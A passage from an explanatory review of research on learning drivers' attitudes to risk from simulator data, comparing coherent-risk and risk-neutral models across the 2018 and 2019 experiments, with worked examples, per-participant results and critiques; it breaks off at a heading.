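| Leaving the road | $\log(1 + e^{0.5(\lvert s \rvert-2)}) - \log 2$ when $\lvert s \rvert > 2$ |

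The cost is lowest at 2.5 metres, where the cars are on the edge of a collision. Before weighting, it is 0.62 at one metre closer and only 0.025 at one metre farther away. It keeps rising with distance, and at 25 metres behind the leader it reaches 0.71, slightly more than at one metre too close.

The weights can change this balance, but they cannot make the cost jump when the cars touch. The cost in the joystick experiment had no such jump either.

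### Why cutting no longer works

Cutting the simplex requires knowing the cost of reacting to each possible manoeuvre, including those that did not happen. In the joystick model, the researchers could calculate the reactions to those manoeuvres because no uncertain events followed them.

A driver who plans over two draws has to react to one manoeuvre while preparing for the next. With four possible manoeuvres at each draw, there are 16 possible futures, and the participant experiences only one. If the leader accelerates, for example, the researchers don't observe what the driver would have done if it had decelerated. Working out that response requires knowing how strongly the driver would have guarded against a further deceleration, which depends on the envelope the researchers are trying to find.

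The model assumes that the driver makes a new plan every 1.5 seconds, halfway through the previous one. Even for the future that does happen, only the first half of each plan has to match what the participant does.

Singh and colleagues found that the conditions for an optimal plan were no longer linear in the unknown quantities, so the search for a cut was no longer a linear program. They considered the resulting problem intractable.

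### An envelope made of bounds

The replacement method fixes the directions of the envelope's sides in advance and lets the data decide how far in to push each side:

$$\mathcal{P}_r = \left\{ q \in \Delta^4 : a_j^{\top} q \leq b_j - r_j, \;\; j = 1, \dots, 8 \right\}.$$

Here $\Delta^4$ is the probability simplex for four manoeuvres, and $a_j$ is the fixed direction of side $j$. $b_j$ is the largest value of $a_j^{\top} q$ over the simplex, so side $j$ removes nothing when its offset $r_j$ is zero. Increasing $r_j$ moves the side inwards.

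Singh and colleagues chose eight directions, two for each manoeuvre, which makes the formula much simpler than it looks. One side of each pair gives the manoeuvre a lowest possible probability and the other gives it a highest:

$$r_i^{\text{low}} \leq q_i \leq 1 - r_i^{\text{high}}.$$

The envelope contains every distribution that satisfies all four pairs of bounds. Conditional value-at-risk at level 0.5 is a special case, with no lower bounds and with upper bounds of 0.6 for the three common manoeuvres and 0.2 for the lane change.

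Bounds of this kind cannot express a belief that links two manoeuvres, such as "braking is at least as likely as accelerating", because that would need a side in a different direction. The method allows more directions, and Singh and colleagues suggested taking them from the cuts that the 2017 method makes, but they used only the eight in this experiment.

### Working out a worst case

When each manoeuvre's probability has a lower and an upper bound, the worst case is easy to find by hand. Every manoeuvre first gets its lowest possible probability. The remaining probability goes to the manoeuvre with the highest cost until it reaches its upper bound, then to the one with the next highest cost, and so on until none is left. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey of planning with uncertain probabilities, describes the same procedure for any problem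 in which each probability lies within an interval.

The bounds and costs in this table are invented.

| Leader's manoeuvre | Bounds | True probability | Cost if close | Worst case if close | Cost if far | Worst case if far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Accelerates | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.1 |
| Decelerates | 0.5 to 0.85 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.5 |
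| Changes lane | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.1 |

Take a driver who stays close. The lower bounds use up 0.6 of the probability and leave 0.4. Deceleration has the highest cost, so it gets another 0.35, which takes it to its upper bound of 0.85. The remaining 0.05 goes to the lane change, the next highest cost. The risk-adjusted cost is

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 + 0.85 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 3 = 8.8.$$

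Under the true probabilities, the expected cost of staying close is 4.2.

For a driver who hangs back, acceleration has the highest cost and deceleration the lowest. The same procedure gives deceleration its minimum probability of 0.5, and the risk-adjusted cost is 3.3, lower than the expected cost of 4.1 under the true probabilities. The "worst case" can be better than the true average because this envelope does not contain the true probabilities. The modeled driver is sure that the leader rarely accelerates, and so underestimates the cost of hanging back.

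### A short menu of manoeuvres for the driver

A real driver can combine braking and steering in endlessly many ways, so Singh and colleagues kept the calculation manageable by limiting the modelled driver to a small set of choices. For each participant, they used K-means clustering to group similar pedal and steering inputs recorded during the fitting minute. The centres of 15 groups became the choices for the next 1.5 seconds, and a coarser set of 5 became the choices for the 1.5 seconds after that. To support planning the near future in more detail, the researchers cited the same study of walking that Majumdar and colleagues had used to defend a short horizon.

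The menu weakens the prepare-react model considerably. In this experiment, the prepare phase starts 0.7 seconds before a draw and the react phase ends 0.8 seconds after it. Each item on the menu is a fixed sequence of pedal and steering movements covering both phases, so the modelled driver commits to 1.5 seconds of movements before knowing what the leader will do. It can respond only when the next sequence begins, whereas real participants could brake as soon as they saw the leader slow.

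This simplification makes following closely more dangerous in the model than it was in the simulator. Fitting the model to a participant who stays close anyway would tend to lower either the probability of deceleration or the weight on being too close. The risk-neutral model uses the same menu and has the same problem, but fitting it can change only the weights.

### Risk over two stages

The model evaluates each plan backwards, starting with its second half. Suppose the driver has chosen sequence $u$ and the leader has drawn manoeuvre $j$. The risk-adjusted cost of following up with sequence $u'$ is

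$$\tau_2(u' \mid u, j) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}_r} \sum_{k=1}^{4} q_k \, C_2(u', k \mid u, j),$$

where $C_2$ is the cost of the second 1.5 seconds if the leader's next manoeuvre is $k$. This is the calculation from the table. The driver then needs a single number, $V(u, j)$, for how costly the second half is likely to be after $u$ and $j$. The risk-adjusted cost of the whole plan is

$$\tau_1(u) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}_r} \sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j \left[ C_1(u, j) + V(u, j) \right],$$

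where $C_1$ is the cost of the first 1.5 seconds. With 15 sequences, 4 manoeuvres, 5 more sequences and 4 more manoeuvres, the computer has to work out 1,200 second-stage costs for each decision.

If the driver always made the best choice, $V$ would be the lowest of the five values of $\tau_2$. Singh and colleagues used a softened minimum instead, because a sudden switch from one best choice to another would make the fitting harder. In the derivation it is

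$$V(u,j) = -\log \sum_{u'} e^{-\tau_2(u' \mid u, j)}.$$

If all five follow-up sequences have a cost of 4, this formula gives about 2.4, as though having several equally good options were valuable in itself. For the experiment, the researchers switched to a weighted average of the five costs that gives lower costs more weight. They did so for numerical stability, but the average is also easier to interpret, since five costs of 4 now give exactly 4.

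The same envelope applies at both stages, and the driver again assumes the worst distribution in it after every possible first manoeuvre, so caution compounds. If deceleration can have a probability of up to 0.85, the driver may plan as though two decelerations in a row had a probability of 0.72, when the true probability is 0.09.

Singh and colleagues chose this nested form because it keeps the driver's judgements consistent over time, but it also makes the driver more pessimistic than ignorance of the probabilities alone would justify. Suilen and colleagues describe this kind of planning as a game against an imaginary opponent who sets the probabilities. They distinguish versions in which the opponent's earlier choices restrict later ones from versions in which they do not, and the driving model is of the second kind. A participant who did not know the leader's probabilities, but realised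 that they never changed, would assume that the opponent kept to one choice throughout. The resulting worst case would be no higher than the model's, and often lower.

### From costs to choices

The 2017 method treated every movement of the joystick as optimal. The 2018 model allows for mistakes. The driver chooses among the 15 sequences at random, with probabilities

$$P(u) = \frac{e^{-\beta \tau_1(u)}}{\sum_{\tilde{u}} e^{-\beta \tau_1(\tilde{u})}},$$

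so that a sequence becomes exponentially more likely as its risk-adjusted cost falls. The number $\beta$ controls how consistent the driver is. At zero all the sequences are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the driver almost always chooses the best one.

Suppose the driver could only stay close or hang back, with the costs from the table and $\beta = 1$. The coherent-risk model assigns 8.8 to staying close and 3.3 to hanging back, so it predicts that the driver will hang back with a probability of more than 99 per cent. The risk-neutral model assigns 4.2 and 4.1, so it predicts hanging back with a probability of about 52 per cent.

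The exponential rule has worked well for modelling drivers. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to model the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from more than 100,000 miles of GPS data. Drivers rarely take perfect routes, and often no sensible cost function makes all their routes optimal. The rule allows for this by making a slightly worse route only slightly less likely. For 53 per cent of held-out trips, the model's most likely route matched at least 90 per cent of the driver's route by distance. A model that assumed drivers take the fastest route did so for 43 per cent.

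Ziebart and colleagues derived the rule by considering the ways of assigning probabilities to routes that match the average features of the recorded routes, and choosing the one that assumes the least beyond that. To extend the rule to problems with random events, they assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour, but randomness is central to the driving simulator task. Singh and colleagues accepted that the original justification does not carry over to their model, and used the rule because it had worked well without that justification.

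The researchers required the six feature weights to add up to 1, on the grounds that multiplying every cost by the same number does not change which action is best. That reasoning works for a driver who always chooses the best action, but under the exponential rule, doubling every cost makes the driver more consistent, exactly as doubling $\beta$ does. Because the sum of the weights is fixed, a participant's consistency depends largely on $\beta$, which the researchers did not fit.

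### Fitting the bounds and the weights

For each 1.5-second segment $t$ of the fitting minute, the researchers found the sequence $u_t^*$ on the menu that came closest to what the participant had done. They then looked for the offsets $r$ and weights $w$ that maximise the average log-probability of those sequences,

$$\max_{r,\, w} \; \frac{1}{D} \sum_{t=1}^{D} \log P_{r,w}(u_t^*),$$

where $D$ is the number of segments. That means estimating eight offsets and six weights from roughly 40 choices per participant.

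In the joystick experiment, the researchers learned the weights from the reactions before they estimated the envelope. Here they fitted both together, starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it in the direction that raises the likelihood. The likelihood can have several peaks, so this procedure may stop at a peak that is not the highest.

A bound that never affects the driver's worst case has no effect on the likelihood, so the data cannot determine its position. Bounds can also become redundant. In the table, the upper bounds on the other three manoeuvres add up to 0.5, which already guarantees that deceleration has a probability of at least 0.5. To keep the calculation well behaved, the fitting procedure tightened redundant bounds by 0.01, provided that some distributions still satisfied all the bounds. The exact position of a fitted bound may therefore depend partly on this adjustment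 as well as on the participant's driving.

### What the new method gave up

Singh and colleagues acknowledged that their method no longer guarantees that the inferred envelope contains the true one, which was the main guarantee of the 2017 method. A fitted envelope can be too small, too large, or in the wrong part of the simplex. The proof that cutting eventually produces an envelope that predicts the same actions as the true one doesn't apply either.

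The guarantee was less useful in practice than it sounds, because real participants make mistakes and the researchers had to estimate their costs. Under maximum likelihood, one careless movement is only one unlikely choice among 40, so the rest of the driving can outweigh it. The new method also has no built-in tendency to predict extreme caution when the data are uninformative, a tendency that seems to have caused the problem with participant 9 in the joystick game.

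### The risk-neutral model

The risk-neutral model uses the same recursion and the same exponential rule. The only change is that the average cost under the true probabilities replaces the highest average cost over the envelope, at both stages. For the first stage this gives

$$\tau_1^{\text{neutral}}(u) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} p_j \left[ C_1(u, j) + V^{\text{neutral}}(u, j) \right],$$

with $p = (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1)$. Singh and colleagues also tried risk-neutral models with other horizons, but planning over two draws consistently gave the best predictions, so they used that version in the comparison.

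The risk-neutral model has its own six weights, fitted to the same minute of driving. This makes it a stronger baseline than the risk-neutral model in the joystick experiment, because fitting can now adjust the distance penalties to account for a participant who stays farther back.

The baseline still assumes that participants know the true probabilities, so it could poorly predict the behavior of a risk-neutral participant who overestimated how often the leader decelerates.

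### Measuring the errors

Both models give a probability for each of the 15 sequences instead of a single prediction, so the error has to take all of them into account. For segment $t$ of the held-out driving, the error in the gap between the cars is

$$\Delta x_t = \sum_{u} P(u) \sqrt{\sum_k \left( \hat{x}_{k}(u) - x_{k} \right)^2},$$

where $x_k$ is the real gap at time step $k$ of the segment and $\hat{x}_k(u)$ is the gap that would result from sequence $u$. The computer works out how far each sequence is from what the participant did, then averages these distances using the model's own probabilities. If a model gives 80 per cent to a sequence with an error of 2 and 20 per cent to one with an error of 10, it scores 3.6. A steady miss of one metre scores about 4.

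The researchers used the same formula for the sideways distance between the cars and for their relative speeds in both directions. For each segment, they calculated the percentage by which the coherent-risk model's error was lower than the risk-neutral model's, then averaged these percentages over the 51 segments for each participant.

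## The 2018 driving simulator experiment: results for each driver

On the held-out driving, the coherent-risk model predicted the forward distance between the cars better than the risk-neutral model for all ten participants, by 2.6 to 22 per cent. The table shows each person's average percentage improvement. Negative numbers mean the risk-neutral model did better.

| Participant | Forward distance | Forward speed | Sideways distance | Sideways speed |
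|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 | 22.5 |

Singh and colleagues discussed participants 2, 5 and 4 in detail. (Versions of their paper number the participants differently, and in one of them these three are participants 1, 6 and 7.)

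No driver's result was as poor under the coherent-risk model as that of participant 9 in the joystick game, whose error doubled. In the forward direction, the model did worse only on participant 4's speed, by 0.3 per cent. Some of the sideways percentage changes are as large as the forward ones, but the sideways errors were only 0.19 to 0.42 metres to begin with.

### Participant 2: far back, expecting the leader to brake

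Participant 2 stayed about six car lengths behind the leader on average, or about 25 metres at roughly 4.2 metres per car, although the instructions were to follow as closely as possible. The cost function is lowest at 2.5 metres whatever the weights, and the coherent-risk model explains the larger gap mostly through its envelope.

The fitted envelope gives deceleration a probability between about 0.5 and 0.85, although the true value was 0.3. It gives acceleration a narrow range of low probabilities. Singh and colleagues concluded that the participant overweighted deceleration and was unsure how likely it was. The whole range for deceleration lies above the true value, so a driver who was just wrong about the leader might also produce it.

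With this envelope, the model had a lower error than the risk-neutral model in almost all 51 segments. The average improvement was 22.0 per cent for distance and 23.1 per cent for speed.

The cost function suggests that, for much of the drive, the modelled driver is responding to a difference in speed from the leader rather than to the risk of a crash. The penalty for being too close is zero beyond 2.5 metres. From six car lengths back, it affects a plan only if the gap could shrink by almost 23 metres within the three seconds that the driver plans ahead, which requires an average closing speed of about 7.6 metres per second. The penalty for travelling at a different speed from the leader applies at any distance, so a mismatch of 5 metres per second adds 0.28 to the cost, before weighting, whether the cars are 5 metres apart or 50.

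A driver who expects the leader to slow down therefore has two reasons to hold back that are unrelated to collisions. Slowing down early keeps the speeds matched, and the gap will shrink anyway when the leader brakes, so the driver gains less by speeding up to close it. At shorter distances, the collision penalty becomes possible. From four car lengths, the closing speed needed to incur it falls to about 4.8 metres per second.

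### Four bad predictions

The risk-neutral model did much better than the coherent-risk model in four of participant 2's segments. These segments pull the average down heavily because doubling the risk-neutral model's error counts as −100 per cent, while halving it counts as only +50 per cent. The 22 per cent average gain includes them.

In the earliest of the four, the participant sped up and the gap shrank. The coherent-risk model predicted weaker acceleration, as expected from an envelope in which the leader is likely to brake and unlikely to speed up.

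Two more came close together in the middle of the drive, where the model predicted that the participant would brake about one segment (1.5 seconds) earlier than they did. Singh and colleagues attributed this to the wide range of probabilities for deceleration and suggested that more driving data would narrow that range.

The last failure came at the end, with the cars six lengths apart. This time the participant braked harder than the model predicted. Singh and colleagues again pointed to the high probability of deceleration, combined with the penalty for a large gap, which hard braking makes even larger.

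They attributed the first and last failures to slight overfitting of the envelope's bounds, and expected more data to help with all four. Overfitting is plausible with only about 40 choices to learn from. But the model was too cautious in the first three cases and not cautious enough in the fourth, so moving the bounds to fix the early braking would not necessarily fix the late, hard braking. Someone would have to refit the model with more data to see whether that fixes both.

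Chen and colleagues interpreted this envelope similarly, as an estimate that needed more informative driving data to make it more precise. But they pointed out that additional data isn't always available. For example, a factory robot that works with a series of people has to learn each person's attitude to risk during the short time they share a task.

The modelled driver may also brake early because it commits to 1.5 seconds of movements at a time, which more data would not change. If the leader might brake during the coming segment, the modelled driver has to brake in advance, whereas a real driver can wait and see. The modelled driver brakes one segment early, which is about the error this would produce.

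### Does it fail only when little is at stake?

Singh and colleagues noted that in all four failures the cars were roughly five to six lengths apart. They contrasted these with an episode in which participant 2 had come within four car lengths of the leader, close enough for a real risk of collision if the leader had braked. The coherent-risk model predicted with a probability of about 0.89 that the participant would brake to widen the gap, and the participant did. The risk-neutral model spread its probability over many movements, and its most likely predictions had the participant moving even closer, which the researchers called "quite absurd". They concluded that when the coherent-risk model does worse, it does so at moments of low risk.

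If this is true in general, it matters more than the average improvement, because a robot can safely mispredict a car that is 25 metres from danger. But the evidence is thin, consisting of four failures and one highlighted success, all from 76.5 seconds of driving by one person. Participant 2 was far from the leader for most of that time, so most of the predictions that could fail were made at long range anyway.

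Participant 4 followed the leader at about three car lengths for the whole drive, which provides a better test of close-range prediction. This was closer than participant 2 was in the episode that Singh and colleagues treated as critical, yet the two models did about equally well over participant 4's drive. Following closely is evidently not enough to give the coherent-risk model an advantage.

A defender could reply that the advantage should appear when a cautious driver is closer to the leader than they want to be, and that participant 4 was not cautious. That seems right, but it narrows the original claim to what feels risky to a particular person, whereas safety depends on how likely the cars are to collide. One could test the original claim by sorting all 510 held-out segments from the ten drives by how soon the cars would collide if the leader braked, then comparing the models' errors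 at each level of danger.

Errors at long range can also be harmful, because five or six car lengths is enough room for another car to merge. If an autonomous car waiting to merge predicts that the follower will brake 1.5 seconds earlier than the follower does, it will overestimate the gap.

### Participant 5: unsure whether the leader will accelerate

Participant 5's envelope, almost the opposite of participant 2's, gives deceleration a very low probability and allows a wide range for acceleration. The coherent-risk model's error was 13.3 per cent lower for distance and 14.3 per cent lower for speed, with gains throughout the held-out drive. Singh and colleagues described the participant as averse to ambiguity. In their account, uncertainty about acceleration led the participant to brake several times in advance to keep a "safe" distance, and the coherent-risk model predicted these manoeuvres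 better.

The envelope seems unlikely to produce this braking. The gap widens if the leader accelerates, so a driver who guards against that should stay close. A driver who is almost certain that the leader won't brake also has little reason to keep a safe distance.

A worked example with invented bounds shows the direction of the effect. It uses the same costs as the earlier example of staying close or hanging back in this simulator.

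| Leader's manoeuvre | Bounds | Cost if close | Worst case if close | Cost if far | Worst case if far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Accelerates | 0.2 to 0.7 | 2 | 0.65 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Decelerates | 0 to 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0 |
| Changes lane | 0 to 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 |

With an envelope like participant 5's, the risk-adjusted cost is 2.3 for staying close and 5.5 for hanging back, compared with 4.2 and 4.1 under the true probabilities. This makes the driver much more inclined to stay close.

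Participant 5's feature weights differ between the coherent-risk and risk-neutral models, and this difference could explain some or all of the braking. The braking could also be a side effect of keeping up with the leader. A driver who speeds up in case the leader accelerates has to brake when it doesn't, which would look like caution. Either way, the improvement in predictions for participant 5 is much better established than the description of this person as ambiguity-averse.

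### Participant 4: no sign of caution

For participant 4, the fitted envelope is small and isn't skewed towards any manoeuvre. The coherent-risk model's predictions were 2.6 per cent better for distance and 0.3 per cent worse for speed. Singh and colleagues classed this participant as risk neutral and took their short following distance as further evidence.

They considered the tie unsurprising because the risk-neutral model is a special case of the coherent-risk model, but that guarantees a match only on the driving used for fitting. The coherent-risk model's eight extra adjustable numbers could easily have worsened its predictions on held-out driving, as seems to have happened occasionally with participant 2. They did not noticeably worsen the predictions for participant 4. This is a modest success for the method, because a model that classified every driver as cautious would be useless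 for telling drivers apart.

The shape of the envelope is less informative about what participant 4 knew. A driver who had no idea how the leader behaved and treated all four manoeuvres as equally likely would assign each a probability of 0.25. This is very close to the true probability of 0.3 for each of the three common manoeuvres, so the driving probably can't show whether participant 4 had learned the leader's habits or had never thought about them.

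The short gap also has more than one possible explanation. Participant 4 may have had quicker reactions than participant 2, or more practice with racing games, and so needed less room to be equally safe. Or participant 4 may have taken the instruction to follow closely more seriously.

### The spread across the ten drivers

Singh and colleagues reported that the coherent-risk model gave a noticeable improvement for participants 2, 5, 6 and 9, which they attributed to greater aversion to risk or ambiguity. For the more risk-neutral participants, they said, the gains were smaller or the models performed comparably.

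A gradual range from near risk neutrality to strong caution would fit the results in the table at least as well as two types of driver. The improvements in forward distance, from largest to smallest, are 22.0, 18.6, 14.9, 13.3, 10.1, 9.7, 7.5, 3.9, 3.3 and 2.6 per cent. The gap between the four highlighted participants and the other six is 3.2 percentage points, slightly less than the gap between participants 9 and 6, who are both highlighted. For forward speed, participant 1 improved by 12.7 per cent and participant 6 by 13.0 per cent, but only participant 6 is highlighted.

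The size of the gain is also weak evidence of what kind of attitude a person has. Participants 2 and 5 both had large gains, but their envelopes lean in opposite directions. A large gain means that the risk-neutral model, with its fixed probabilities and limited set of features, described the person badly. Caution about braking is one possible reason. It would be circular to call someone cautious because the coherent-risk model predicts them better, and then to attribute the better prediction to their caution. The envelopes and following distances are separate evidence, and they support the label "cautious" most clearly for participant 2.

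Another simulator study also found that drivers differed when they faced the same manoeuvres. Itkonen, Pekkanen and colleagues (2017), in *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style*, had 15 people each follow a car for about 30 kilometres while it moved between four speeds, from 10 to 80 kilometres per hour. They randomised the timing of the speed changes so that participants could not predict them. Some people followed closely and drove jerkily, while others stayed farther back and drove smoothly. The researchers called these styles "intensive" and "calm".

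These participants were told to drive normally, so their gaps are not directly comparable with those of people trying to stay as close as possible. But the study suggests that drivers may hang back because it makes for a smoother drive, whatever their attitude to risk. A driver might well be both cautious and fond of a smooth ride, and a long gap alone cannot show which matters more to them.

### Could different weights do the same job?

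Singh and colleagues argued that "cost shaping" fails. In this approach, a risk-neutral model might account for a driver who stays far behind by giving closeness a higher cost, without using an envelope, as in the example of following close or far.

Singh and colleagues compared the weights that the two models learned for participants 2 and 5 on the four features that dominate forward driving: being too close, being too far away, travelling at a different speed from the leader, and jerk. For participant 2, the two sets of weights are extremely similar, yet the coherent-risk model predicts this person 22 per cent better. For participant 5, the weights differ, and Singh and colleagues argued that the improvement required both the new weights and the envelope.

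The two models have nearly identical weights for Participant 2, so the difference in their predictions has to come almost entirely from how they handle the leader's uncertain behaviour. The fitting procedure was free to give the risk-neutral model weights that imitate caution, but it did not find any. Such weights could still exist, since the fitting may stop short of the best fit. Starting the search from many different guesses would help to rule this out.

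Participant 5's result is much weaker evidence, because the weights and the treatment of uncertainty changed together, and comparing the weights can't show how much each change contributed. Separating their effects would require predicting the held-out driving with two hybrids, the risk-neutral model with the coherent-risk model's weights and the coherent-risk model with the risk-neutral model's weights. If the first hybrid did almost as well as the full coherent-risk model, the new weights would explain most of participant 5's improvement. That would not be very surprising, given how poorly this participant's envelope accounts for the braking.

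Two people are also a small sample for a general claim about cost shaping. In this experiment, one set of weights fitted to each person, using six features, did not match the coherent-risk model's predictions. Different features might change the result.

### A preferred gap

The most obvious omission from the six features is a preferred following distance for each driver. The risk-neutral model can put a low weight on being too far away, so that a large gap is penalised only slightly, but it cannot represent a driver who is trying to keep a gap of 25 metres. A driver who barely cares about distance has little reason to fall back after drifting closer. This may be why the risk-neutral model's predictions were so uncertain when participant 2 came within four car lengths of the leader.

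Other researchers have let the preferred distance vary. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning* (2021) includes a feature that measures how far the gap is from a desired value. That value depends on a minimum safe clearance and on time headway, the number of seconds by which the follower trails the leader. *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023) describes a system that learns a reward over combinations of speed and gap from a driver's own driving. The gap with the highest reward at each speed is the one the driver prefers, and the cruise control can then aim for it.

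A risk-neutral model that gave participant 2 a preferred gap of 25 metres would also predict braking in the episode where the coherent-risk model did so well, when the gap falls below 17 metres. It would do so without an envelope or an inflated probability of deceleration, so this episode cannot distinguish caution about the leader from a fixed preference for a long gap. A fair comparison would add a preferred gap to both models and check whether the envelope still improves the predictions.

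Even if it did not, participant 2 could still be cautious. People may prefer long gaps because the car in front might brake, so the preference may itself be a result of caution. Changing the danger would help distinguish a cautious driver from one who simply likes a 25-metre gap. Suppose a display showed participant 2, before each draw, that the leader was about to hold its speed. Participant 2 would move closer if they had been guarding against deceleration, but would stay put if they simply liked the gap.

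Lazzati and Metelli's model represents a person's attitude to risk with a learnable utility function. They similarly showed that observed behaviour only partly determines this function, and that observing the same person in several environments reduces the problem. Singh and colleagues observed each participant following only one leader, with one set of manoeuvres and one set of probabilities. A second drive, behind a leader that the participants knew rarely braked, would have revealed more about participant 2's weights than another minute of the first drive.

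## The 2019 experiment with a leader that chooses informative manoeuvres

In the first two experiments, the leader drew its manoeuvres from fixed probabilities, regardless of what the participant had already revealed. In 2019 Chen and colleagues, a group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a leader that favours manoeuvres likely to reveal something new. It worked well on artificial decision-makers. The group also recorded people in a driving simulator, but the leader still used fixed probabilities, and the researchers only checked afterwards which manoeuvres their method would have favoured.

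The 2019 experiment was based on the idea that a robot causes much of the uncertainty that people around it face. An autonomous car, for example, decides when to slow down in front of someone, so it can create an informative situation rather than wait for one.

### Cuts that remove nothing

Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid redundant cuts, which they blamed for participant 9's poor fit in the joystick game. In one simulated run of the 2017 method with three possible outcomes, the choices at steps 10 and 29 trimmed the envelope, but those at steps 31 and 47 did not. Making useful cuts early helps because the algorithm can then restrict its calculations to the remaining region, which makes later cuts tighter.

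With three outcomes, each cut is a straight line across the triangle. Its angle depends only on how the costs of the three outcomes compare, given what the person did, so the algorithm can work out the angle without solving the linear program that determines how far into the triangle the line sits.

Subtracting the average cost from each of the three costs gives the direction of a cut. If a driver's chosen gap would cost 1 if the leader keeps its speed, 1 if it accelerates and 10 if it decelerates, the average is 4 and the direction is (−3, −3, 6). This cut limits how much probability the envelope can give to deceleration. Costs of 2, 2 and 8 give (−2, −2, 4), which points the same way, so a second cut is useful only if it lies further inside the envelope. Costs of 1, 7 and 1 give (−2, 4, −2), which points 120 degrees away and limits the probability of acceleration instead.

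### Scoring the manoeuvres

Before each draw, the algorithm gives every manoeuvre $j$ a score:

$$U(j) = -\sum_{k \in K} \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(\varphi_k, \varphi') \mid j\right].$$

Here $K$ is the set of past decisions whose cuts removed something, $\varphi_k$ is the direction of the cut from decision $k$, and $\varphi'$ is the predicted direction of the next cut if the leader performs manoeuvre $j$. The cosine is 1 for cuts in the same direction, 0 for cuts at right angles and −1 for cuts in opposite directions. A manoeuvre therefore scores highly if it is likely to produce a cut in a different direction from the earlier ones.

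The next cut depends on what the person does, which depends on the envelope the algorithm is trying to find. To avoid this circularity, Chen and colleagues scored each manoeuvre as if the person would act at random. In one example, they sampled 1,000 possible next cuts for each manoeuvre, with every available action equally likely. They acknowledged that the score is more reliable when the sampled directions are close together.

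The leader then draws its manoeuvre with probabilities

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U(j)}}{\sum_i e^{U(i)}}.$$

Suppose that the only useful cut so far came from costs of 1, 1 and 10, and that the leader has two manoeuvres to choose from. The first is sure to repeat that cut's direction, so it scores −1. The second is sure to produce the cut from costs of 1, 7 and 1, so it scores 0.5, and the leader picks it with a probability of about 0.82. The leader still picks the first with a probability of about 0.18, which is sensible because an old direction may have something left to cut. Chen and colleagues pointed out that there is generally no way to tell whether a cut has reached the envelope's edge without knowing the true envelope.

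At step 7 of one simulated run, the rule gave the three manoeuvres probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.17. The algorithm drew the first manoeuvre, and the next choice removed a region. In the run with wasted cuts at steps 31 and 47, that region was still untouched at step 47.

Because the score adds up the cosines, opposite cuts cancel out. After two useful cuts in exactly opposite directions, repeating either one scores 0, because its cosines with the two are 1 and −1. A cut at right angles to both also scores 0, although it would cut into a new side of the envelope. Comparing each predicted cut with only the most similar earlier one would avoid this problem.

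### Artificial decision-makers

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on six randomly generated systems, each with its own artificial decision-maker. Each system had ten state variables and five controls, and one of three random events determined how it changed at each step. The decision-maker always chose the best action for its envelope. This envelope was the smallest convex region containing 20 random points in the triangle. The researchers gave the algorithm the cost function, so it had to find only the envelope.

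The researchers ran the original and adaptive methods 30 times each on every system, with 100 steps per run. After every step, they used the current estimate of the envelope to predict 200 test actions and measured the mean squared error.

The original method often learned quickly too, but in some runs a series of redundant choices slowed it, so its error varied a lot from run to run. With the adaptive rule, informative choices tended to come earlier, and the error fell faster on average and varied less between runs. The lower variation may matter more than the faster average learning for a robot that gets only one short session with each person, because it makes an unlucky session less likely.

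The test favoured the method in at least two ways. If the 20 points were spread evenly, the envelopes would cover about two-thirds of the triangle on average, which would mean that the decision-makers were very cautious and the algorithm had relatively little to remove. A nearly risk-neutral person has a much smaller envelope, and the adaptive rule might help either more or less for them.

The decision-makers also never made the kind of mistake that leads to a wrong cut. Redundant cuts do no harm, but an adaptive leader steers towards regions where every cut, right or wrong, has an effect.

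### Driving in CARLA

The human participants drove in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using a Logitech steering wheel and pedals. They followed the leader in a single lane, with instructions not to collide with it. Every 4 seconds the leader kept its speed, accelerated or decelerated. The researchers told participants about these three manoeuvres and their timing but not their probabilities. A panel on the screen showed the distance to the leader and the difference in speed.

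Each drive lasted 5 minutes and 20 seconds and had 80 stages, the first 40 of which were a warm-up. During the warm-up, participants could form an impression of how the leader behaved, and their reactions provided data for learning the feature weights. The leader used the same probabilities throughout.

The published probabilities are 0.3 for keeping speed, 0.4 for accelerating and 0.4 for decelerating. These add up to 1.1, so at least one must be a misprint. Chen and colleagues did not report how many people took part, even in the revised version of 23 September 2019.

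The driver model resembled the one from the joystick experiment, with one draw per plan, preceded by a prepare phase. The prepare phase lasted 2.2 seconds instead of 0.3, and the react phase lasted 1.8 seconds. The cost had four features, much like those Singh and colleagues used for forward driving, but the preferred gap was 7 metres instead of 2.5. Before weighting, the cost was 2.36 for being one metre too close and 0.28 for being one metre too far away.

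The score also works differently in the driving version. In the artificial tests, the leader's choice puts the decision-maker in a new situation, and the score concerns the decision that follows. In the driving version, the leader chooses after the participant has finished preparing, and the score concerns the cut from that same stage. The choice determines only which reaction the researchers see, so they still have to calculate the other two, as in the joystick experiment. To score a manoeuvre, the algorithm samples possible reactions from a menu of 15, recalculates the cost of that one manoeuvre for each reaction, and works out how the direction of the cut would change.

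### Stage 25

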